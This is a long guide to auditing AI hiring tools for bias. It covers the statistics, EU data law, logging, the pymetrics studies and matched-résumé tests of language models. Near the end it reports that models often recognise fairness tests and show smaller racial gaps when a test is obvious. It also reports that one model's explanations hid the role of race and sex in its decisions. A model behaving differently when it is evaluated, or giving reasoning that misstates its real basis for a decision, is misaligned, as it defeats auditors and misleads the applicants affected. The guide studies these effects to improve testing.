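Other errors exaggerate the gap. Suppose the auditor labels everyone in group B correctly but mistakes 20 people from group A for members of group B because they live in wealthier, mostly B neighbourhoods. If the tool selected 11 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80 people in group A, the measured rates are 24 ÷ 80 = 30% for A and 61 ÷ 120 = 51% for B. The measured ratio is 0.59, although the true ratio is still 0.70.

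An auditor who infers applicants' demographic groups should test the method on people who have stated their group, and report the error rate for each group and for selected and rejected applicants separately. New York City's Local Law 144 avoids inference errors by barring inferred group data, but applicants who didn't state their group are then left out of the comparison, which may leave too few people even in a large dataset. Instead of excluding them, an auditor can calculate the range of results that the missing answers allow.

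### Europe's rules on sensitive data

Testing whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires processing data about ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally forbids processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Guessing ethnicity from a surname is unlikely to avoid the ban, because it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin. Explicit consent is one exception, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse an employer.

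The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed only providers, broadly the developers, of "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told Breeze, a dating app, that it could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The Act's permission would not have helped Breeze, because dating apps are not high-risk.

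Lawmakers widened the permission in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. A new Article 4a extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes.
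3. It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data.
4. The data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
5. It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed them.

The extension to deployers matters for audits of tools in use because a high-risk provider's permission is tied to checking the datasets used in development, while an employer's can cover bias that arises from how it uses the tool. The permission already applies, although the Act's main requirements for high-risk hiring tools don't start until 2 December 2027.

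Article 4a doesn't mention independent auditors, and the fourth condition may exclude them. An auditor working under the employer's instructions might not count as an "other party", but the text doesn't say so. A cautious auditor could write the code, watch the employer run it, and receive only totals for each group. This protects applicants' privacy but makes it harder to detect altered data. The fifth condition also means that a second auditor can't repeat the work once the employer has deleted the group data, though the code and group totals should at least remain available.

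The GDPR still applies, so an organisation also needs an ordinary legal basis for the processing. Providers of high-risk systems can rely on their legal duty to check for bias once that duty applies. Article 4a creates no such duty for deployers, so a private employer would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which gives applicants a right to object. If many people from one group object, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

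In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged restraint, recommending strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, National Law Review reports. The Board and the European Commission were also preparing guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. A separate proposal would loosen data protection rules more broadly, but auditors can't rely on it yet, because member states agreed their position on it only on 21 October 2026, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

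### What a deployer should log

Poor records can make an audit impossible even when the law allows it and everyone cooperates. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list inadequate logging and documentation among the main obstacles to AI audits, partly because developers treat documentation as slow and optional. A deployer should keep its own log so that an outsider can audit the tool later without the developer's help. For the imaginary call-centre employer, one entry might look like this:

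| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 48213 | To connect records about the same application |
| Model version | 4.2 | To separate results before and after an update |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 10:32 | To select the audit period and spot changes |
| Input reference | Location of the stored résumé, with a digital fingerprint | To run the same résumé again and check that nobody has altered it |
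| Score | 57 | To calculate the impact ratio at any cut-off |
| Cut-off | 60 | To know which pass mark applied that day |
| Outcome | Tool: not recommended. Final: interviewed | To compare the tool's effect with the employer's |
| Human override | Recruiter 12 approved an interview, citing relevant experience | To measure what human reviewers change |
| Group data | In a separate store, under the same case number | To compare groups without showing recruiters the data |

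A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. The log should include everyone who applied, even those another filter removed before the tool scored them. Otherwise, an auditor will see only the applicants who passed an earlier and possibly biased step. The employer should also write down what each field in the log means, since the staff who set it up may have left by the time of the audit.

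An auditee can still supply unrepresentative data, by accident or on purpose. Besides choosing the period the data covers and overseeing the extraction, the auditor should check the number of entries against an independent count, such as the vendor's invoices if the vendor charges per applicant. The auditor can also run a random sample of stored résumés through the same version of the tool and compare the results with the logged scores. If the employer deposits a cryptographic hash of each month's log with a third party, the auditor can check that nobody has changed the log since.

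## Analysing the decision records

An auditor with a complete log can calculate an impact ratio in minutes. It is harder to decide which records belong in the same calculation, and how far to trust the ratio when a group is small or many applicants did not state their race.

### A worked audit

Suppose an employer uses one vendor's tool to screen applicants for two jobs. To keep the arithmetic simple, every applicant is either Black or White.

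| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 440 of 800 (55%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 0.95 |

If an auditor reports only the pooled figure, the tool will pass comfortably, even though it falls far short of the four-fifths rule in Job B.

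Pooling hides the gap partly by averaging it with Job A, where there is none. If Black applicants had split evenly between the jobs, as White applicants did, their overall selection rate would have been 45%, and the pooled ratio 0.82. But three-quarters of them applied for Job A, where the tool selects a higher share of both groups. That raises their pooled rate to 52.5% and the ratio to 0.95.

Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with the same rates for White and Black applicants. If 300 White and 100 Black people apply for the first job, and 100 White and 300 Black people apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 50% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.6.

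The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job first. If an overall figure is useful, the auditor can compare applicants within each job and add up the results, which statisticians call the Mantel-Haenszel method. In Job B, the tool selected 260 of 600 applicants. At that rate, the 200 Black applicants would have received about 87 places, but they received 60, a shortfall of 27. The shortfall in Job A is zero, so the total is 27. The same calculation on the pooled table gives a shortfall of only 10. The method is useful for an employer with many small jobs, but it can still hide problems if the tool favours one group in some jobs and the other group elsewhere.

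### Whether a gap could be due to chance

An auditor who has every record knows that the tool selected 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants for Job B. It is still uncertain whether the tool would tend to produce a similar gap with other applicants, or whether this year's Black applicants just happened to score badly.

A common way to check is to divide the gap between the selection rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

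> z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the combined selection rate. In Job B, *p* is 260 ÷ 600, or 43.3%. The gap is 0.20 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.043, so z is about 4.7. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because an even-handed tool would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. It would produce a gap as large as Job B's about three times in a million.

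With 20 White and 10 Black applicants, the same selection rates give a z of only about 1.0. The tool would have selected 10 White applicants and 3 Black applicants. If the 13 were chosen at random from all 30 applicants, three or fewer would be Black about 26% of the time. This calculation, called Fisher's exact test, is more reliable than z when the numbers are this small.

Both tests assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. If the same people apply several times and the tool reuses their old scores, the auditor has fewer separate pieces of evidence than records.

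### Practical and statistical significance

Statistical significance measures how hard it is to explain a gap by chance, while the impact ratio measures practical significance, or how much the gap matters to applicants. A gap can be significant by one measure and not the other.

| White and Black applicants | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 4.7 | A large gap that chance is very unlikely to explain |
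| 20 and 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 1.0 | A large gap, but too few people to rule out chance |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 4.5 | A real gap, but a small one |

A range is more informative than a pass or fail on either test. For Job B, a standard 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.48 to 0.76, so even its upper end is below four-fifths. With groups of 20 and 10 applicants, the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.7, which is compatible with severe bias against either group.

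An auditee might describe that second result as "no significant evidence of bias". This is true but misleading, because the audit had little chance of detecting bias even if it existed. An auditor would need about 144 White and 72 Black applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 30%. When a group is too small, the auditor should say that the result is inconclusive, and could add earlier years' records if the tool and pass mark haven't changed.

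### Testing many jobs at once

Analysing each job separately means running many tests, and some will raise false alarms. If an employer uses an unbiased tool for 100 jobs, about five of the jobs will show a statistically significant gap by chance. Also requiring an impact ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, but not all, because chance gaps are largest in jobs with few applicants.

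The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the jobs an auditor flags. It uses each job's p-value, the probability that an even-handed tool would produce a gap at least as large. Suppose an auditor tests ten jobs and five have p-values below 0.05: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The auditor ranks all ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with the limit for its rank. The limits rise in equal steps from 0.005 to 0.050. The third value, 0.012, is the last one within its limit, which is 0.015, so the auditor flags the first three jobs instead of all five.

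The correction also makes it easier to miss real problems. An auditor should report both lists, treating the corrected one as the finding and the uncorrected one as jobs to watch.

### When applicants' groups are missing

Suppose another 200 people applied for Job A but did not state their race. Leaving them out gives an impact ratio of 1.00, but this assumes they resemble the people who answered. An auditor can instead calculate the most extreme results that the missing answers allow.

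Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* other applicants are unlabelled. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected none of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one:

> *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The selection rate for Black applicants in Job A is at least 360 ÷ 800, or 45%, and at most 560 ÷ 800, or 70%. If all the unlabelled applicants are Black, the White selection rate stays at 60%, and the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.17. If some may be White, the White rate can change too, and the range widens to about 0.74 to 1.50.

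The log normally records whether the tool selected each unlabelled applicant, which narrows the range of possible ratios. If the tool selected 120 of the 200, the worst case for Black applicants is that all 80 it rejected are Black and all 120 it selected are White, which gives a ratio of 0.76. In the opposite case, the ratio is 1.33. The audit still can't rule out a failure under the four-fifths rule, but a failure would require an unlikely pattern of missing answers.

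The problem is much worse when most of the answers are missing. In July 2025 BABL AI audited the pymetrics games for New York City's law, using data on applicants from 2024. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' summary of the results, covers 157,198 people who stated their race or ethnicity and leaves out 317,513 who did not. The selection rate for Black applicants was 59.0%, the highest of the groups large enough for the audit to compare. By the formula above, the true figure could be anything from 3% to 98%. Those extremes are not realistic estimates, but they show how much the result depends on the people who answered being typical. The summary would be more useful if it gave the selection rate for everyone who did not answer.

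### What the 2021 pymetrics audit tested

Pymetrics is the best real-world example of how the choice of analysis can change an audit's conclusion, because two research teams examined the vendor in different ways.

The Northeastern team asked five questions and was satisfied with the answers to the first four. These were whether the code correctly tested for bias across two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, whether the models used demographic data, whether doctored training data could let a biased model pass, and whether there were safeguards against human error.

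The fifth question was whether the way pymetrics prepared its data distorted the bias tests. Players sometimes skipped a game or part of one, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median result for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent a group's results. Wilson and colleagues repeated the bias test for one model using other ways to fill the gaps, and the model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

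Pymetrics paid for the audit, but the university received all the money before the team delivered its findings. According to Wilson's *Algorithm Audits*, the contract let the team publish the results, but the team first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. The auditors, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, alone wrote the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit", subject to the audit's stated limits. The conference paper that followed had eight authors, four of them pymetrics employees, though the paper says these employees did not alter the audit's methods or results.

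These were sensible precautions, and the conclusion was reasonable for the questions asked. But the bias tests used a reference group of earlier players, with equal numbers from each demographic group. Applicants for a particular job may be quite different. Pymetrics said it also tested its models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit didn't cover those tests.

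### What 4 million applications showed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to real applicants. Pymetrics supplied records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to ask for the removal of confidential information but could not veto the findings.

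The pooled results looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so every impact ratio was at least 0.90. This agreed with a pooled analysis that pymetrics' own researchers had published in 2023.

The team then analysed each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. It counted adverse impact only when a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

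| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

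Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, not the share that the tool rejected because of race. The shortfall of 11,513 recommendations is about 7% of all applications from Black applicants.

Grouping positions by occupation did not reveal most of the problems. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but about one position in six showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the exception, with overall ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, both below the threshold.

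The difference probably arose because the many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in others, as Job A did in the worked audit. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, instead explains it with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, however, so gaps in opposite directions probably cancelled out less than this example implies.

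The team also looked at combinations of race and sex, which the 2021 audit had left out by agreement. Nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men. The tool did much better when judged by sex alone, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

### How both results can be true

The Northeastern team checked whether pymetrics correctly tested each model on a reference group before release. Bommasani and colleagues measured the results for actual applicants, at a cut-off that may have differed from the ones pymetrics tested. A model can pass the pre-release test and still fail when measured on applicants, so the 2026 findings do not show that the Northeastern team made a mistake.

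Bommasani and colleagues wrongly cite the 2021 paper on their project page as an example of a study that pooled the vendor's data. The Northeastern team examined models one at a time. The criticism fits the 2023 analysis, which is the one Bommasani and colleagues cite in their paper.

The new findings raise doubts about pymetrics' checks after release. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it made "frequent checks" once real applicants were using a model, because the applicant pool could greatly affect the results. If those checks covered each position, they should have caught at least some of the 82. Pymetrics may have found and replaced some of these models later, but the published results don't show whether it did.

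BABL AI's 2025 audit found no impact ratio below 0.9 and passed the product, but it pooled applicants across jobs, so it does not settle whether the problem continues. Bommasani and colleagues say that New York City's official example appears to call for pooling, so the auditor may have been following the rules. Anyone relying on the audit should ask for the same figures by position.

### Repeated rejection

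Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who failed one employer's test might be judged on the same results when applying to another, instead of getting a fresh attempt. In 42 cases, different employers also used the same model.

The models rejected 10% of the people who applied to four positions from all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, which is only about 20 people.

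The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Of the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful passed 52 models. But each person tends to apply for similar jobs. In a simulation that limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

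The findings on repeated rejection are harder to interpret than those on race. Some people may be poor candidates for most of the jobs they want, and careful human recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. For comparison, they used an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of repeated rejection there was close to chance, but the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so none of the candidates were consistently weak. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary differences between applicants.

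### Limits of the study and the vendor's response

About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Pymetrics had told the Northeastern team that over 75% of players stated theirs, but employers could decide whether pymetrics collected this information from their applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not count unlabelled applicants or test positions with too few labelled ones. This is plausible for the number of people affected, but the missing answers could raise or lower the ratio for any single position.

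The study applies an American standard to a worldwide dataset. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so US law would not cover every position. Even where the law does apply, adverse impact does not prove that a test is illegal, because the employer may be able to show that the test is job-related. The researchers could not judge how well the models predicted performance.

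The study also had no data on how the same employers chose people without the tool, so it can't support the statement in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias". It does show that large gaps existed and that the vendor's pooled figures did not reveal them.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Pymetrics deserves some credit for sharing data that other vendors keep secret. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

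### Searching for the cause

An impact ratio shows where a gap is but not what produces it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) interviewed the researchers and asked why the pymetrics models favoured some groups. One of them, Sarah Bana, guessed that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons that may pop, and someone living in poverty may reasonably be more cautious. She also suspected that the employees who served as models of success were not very diverse. She stressed that the study had no causal evidence for either explanation.

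An auditor who can rerun the tool can test such guesses. The open toolkits AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn calculate measures for groups, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that users must assemble the audit themselves. For Job B, the auditor could examine three things.

The auditor gives every applicant the same value for one feature, such as appetite for risk, and scores them again. The auditor should adjust the pass mark so that the tool still selects 260 people, since selecting more people can raise the ratio by itself. If the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.80, that feature explains much of the gap. If the ratio stays the same, the feature may still matter, because a closely related one can take its place. The auditor should also test related features together.

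**Cut-offs.** The auditor recalculates the ratio at other cut-offs. Suppose a lower one would admit 80% of White applicants and 68% of Black applicants. The ratio would be 0.85, but the employer would have 456 people to consider instead of 260. An earlier test result may also not hold at a different cut-off. The model that the Northeastern team tested met the four-fifths rule up to the 80th percentile, which gives little assurance to an employer that takes only the top tenth.

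The auditor checks how the employer chose the employees whom the model treats as successful. If managers chose them by reputation, the vendor could retrain the model on the employees with the best work records and compare the results. When pymetrics could not find a model that was both fair and accurate enough, its analysts sometimes asked the client to reconsider which employees to use.

Biased records can also mislead the auditor. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring. Some models looked unbiased by the usual measures but showed a gap of 10 percentage points after the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. To get better evidence, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first screening stage and see how they do.

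### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Finding the cause does not settle whether the employer must change the tool. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the test under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Even if it does, an employer can lose a disparate-impact case under Title VII by refusing to adopt an alternative that would meet the same business need with less adverse impact.

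Such alternatives may be easier to find for software than for older tests, because a vendor can train hundreds of models on the same data. Many of these models may predict performance about equally well but select different people. If the current model for Job B identifies 74% of good performers with an impact ratio of 0.60, and another identifies 73% with a ratio of 0.85, the employer would struggle to justify keeping the current one.

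Pymetrics searched for features that made its models both accurate and fair, yet some positions still showed adverse impact. One likely reason is that it ran the search on its reference group. A vendor should repeat the search with data from people who applied for the position, then test the resulting model on applicants whose data it did not use in the search.

The law also limits the remedies. Since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so the vendor has to change the model or the cut-off for everyone. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in testing combined groups such as Black women. It held back partly because it could face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise. The 2026 results for Black women suggest that this caution had a downside.

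The auditor can ask the vendor to run the search, and can then check the results and report whether a better model exists. Building the replacement is the vendor's job, because an auditor who designed it would no longer be independent.

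## Testing language models with matched inputs

Each pymetrics model did one job, and the company kept records of the applicants it scored. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to audit. One model may shortlist applicants for one employer and estimate salaries for another, and it may answer in paragraphs instead of scores. Outsiders also rarely have records of a model's decisions. When applicants sued Workday, the court refused to order the company to hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belongs to the employers, according to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*.

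An auditor can avoid these problems by sending the model pairs of made-up résumés that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, such as the name. If the answers differ systematically, the sign caused the difference. As with other test data, the results do not show the impact ratio among real applicants.

### From job advertisements to language models

Economists first used the method on human recruiters. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. In the later experiment with about 83,000 applications, which Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison, Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage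 points.

Language models are much easier to test than recruiters. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names might notice, but auditors can give a model each copy in a separate conversation and repeat the test thousands of times. Researchers also use the method outside hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, tests models' advice on treating pain.

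Early audits of language models disagreed about which groups the models favoured. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) tested models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that these models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. Also in 2024, Gaebler and colleagues found that 11 language models tended to favour women and ethnic minorities, according to *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026).

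### The procedure

1. The auditor chooses a task that the model does in practice, such as deciding whom to interview, and writes the prompt. The employer's own prompt and job advertisements are best.
2. The auditor collects or writes résumés and removes anything that reveals the applicant's group.
3. The auditor copies each résumé once for each group and changes only the group signal. Dozens of names per group are better than one or two, because a model may react to one particular name.
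4. The auditor sends every version in a separate conversation, more than once. Language models can give different answers to the same request, even at the setting meant to prevent this. Repeats with the same name show how much of the variation is noise.
5. The auditor turns each answer into something countable. A yes, a no or a number is easiest. If the answers are in free text, someone has to classify them, preferably without seeing the names.
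6. The auditor compares the answers within each pair and tests whether one group comes out ahead more often than chance would explain.
7. The auditor tries other wordings. If the model compares candidates side by side, the auditor also reverses their order.

Auditors should check that their test can detect bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planted gaps of known size in some of their data. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. An auditor who finds no bias should report how small a gap the test could have detected.

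### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether to interview each of 1,000 applicants, and sends every résumé twice, once with a distinctively White name and once with a distinctively Black one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 420 | 50 |
| White name: reject | 30 | 500 |

The model would interview 47% of the applicants under White names and 45% under Black names, a gap of two percentage points. In 920 pairs the answer was the same for both names. If names had no effect, the other 80 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks whether they do:

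> χ² = (|50 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 361 ÷ 80 = 4.5

A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The z formula for decision records, which treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, would give only 0.9. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences between résumés.

The auditor then resends the White-name versions unchanged, and 60 of the 1,000 answers change. Most of the 80 disagreements are therefore probably noise. Noise should not favour either group, so the split of 50 to 30 is still evidence of bias. The changed answers also show that the model is unreliable for borderline applicants.

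With a reworded prompt, the model favours the White name in 38 pairs and the Black name in 42. The two runs combined give 88 against 72 and a test result of only 1.4, which is not reliable evidence of bias across the two wordings. But if the employer uses the first wording, the first result is the relevant one, and the auditor should repeat that test with more résumés.

The test also assumes 1,000 different résumés. If the auditor had used 250 résumés with four pairs of names each, the four pairs for each résumé would together count as one piece of evidence.

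### What recent hiring audits found

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed how much the prompt affects the results. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models on 111 real information technology résumés, using names to signal race and sex. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were small, at most about two percentage points for the open models.

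The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details taken from Meta's careers page, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the set-ups, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

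The effect of each detail was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference, although they had been a possible explanation for the direction of the gap.

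The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group for 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Reading a model's explanations therefore cannot replace a matched test. The "realistic" prompts were still simpler than real hiring because most lacked a detailed job description, and the résumés all came from one field.

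A much larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), covered 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, close to the gap among human employers in the 83,000-application experiment. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Most of the later models also favoured women.

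Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction reversed because companies changed how they train models to behave. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and one model is weak evidence about a whole generation of models.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the hiring test used only 12 basic résumés and short prompts of the kind that hid the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Averaging across models can also hide differences between them. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger audit.

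### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement, but the same model can also favour different groups in different tasks. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between a man's and a woman's CV, then swapped the names and asked again. Every model chose the woman more often than the man, and overall they chose her 56.9% of the time. When the models rated the CVs one at a time, the difference between the men's and women's ratings was negligible.

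*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five models' salary estimates for 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, so an auditor could truthfully report that it favours women or that it favours men. However, the salary study changed more than names, also describing men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

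The format of the question may matter too. Lukk asked 14 models to judge requests for financial aid. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it, so the reversal may depend on the task.

Results can also differ because audits use different signals of a user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels to indicate a user's race in requests for health, salary and legal advice. Names produced little average difference between responses to Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a difference, but its direction sometimes depended on the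 signal. An audit that changes only names could therefore miss bias against people who write in a dialect.

Some apparent bias comes from mistakes in the audit. Rozado's models chose whichever CV came first 63.5% of the time, so an auditor who always listed men first could mistake this for bias against women. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar error in their own data. A reworded prompt seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants, but the Black names in that part of the test came with weaker applications. When they compared equally strong applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

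### Whether the results hold in real hiring

Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a gap between Emily and Lakisha might partly reflect class. Names can also suggest age, because first names go in and out of fashion. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing names whose other associations are similar, or by using other signals of race. Karvonen and Marks also found racial gaps with anonymous résumés that mentioned either a historically Black university or a mostly White one, although universities differ in prestige too. A real applicant called Lakisha would lose the interview whether the cause was race or class.

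Models may also respond differently when an input looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, one for each racial group, and later asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of answers mentioned such a test. Lukk had models divide $10,000 among people asking for aid. The racial gap was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones.

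These results do not prove that models hide their biases. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, which is a sensible way to treat otherwise identical applications. In an experiment described in *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that they were taking part in an evaluation greatly reduced a bias unrelated to race or sex, but most models showed little sign of suspecting a test without being told. Auditors should still avoid showing a model nearly identical résumés side by side, and can send them separately or mix them with others.

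A more serious limitation is that most employers use a product built on a model, with the vendor's own prompts and filters, which can reduce bias or add to it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise résumés and another score the candidates out of 10. When GPT-4o mini scored the original résumés, average scores differed between groups. When it saw only the sentence in the summary that assessed the candidate's fit for the job, the averages evened out, but individual scores became less stable. With a pass mark of 6, swapping one name for another changed whether the candidate passed 8.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the original résumés.

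Most of the summaries whose assessment changed sharply with the name also changed sharply when the researchers reran them with the same name. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed this. Running each résumé twice is therefore an easy way to find decisions that a person should check, and it doesn't require knowing the applicant's group.

A model can also appear fair because it can't tell good candidates from bad ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested eight AI platforms, and several that seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor should include some plainly unqualified applicants and check that the model rejects them.

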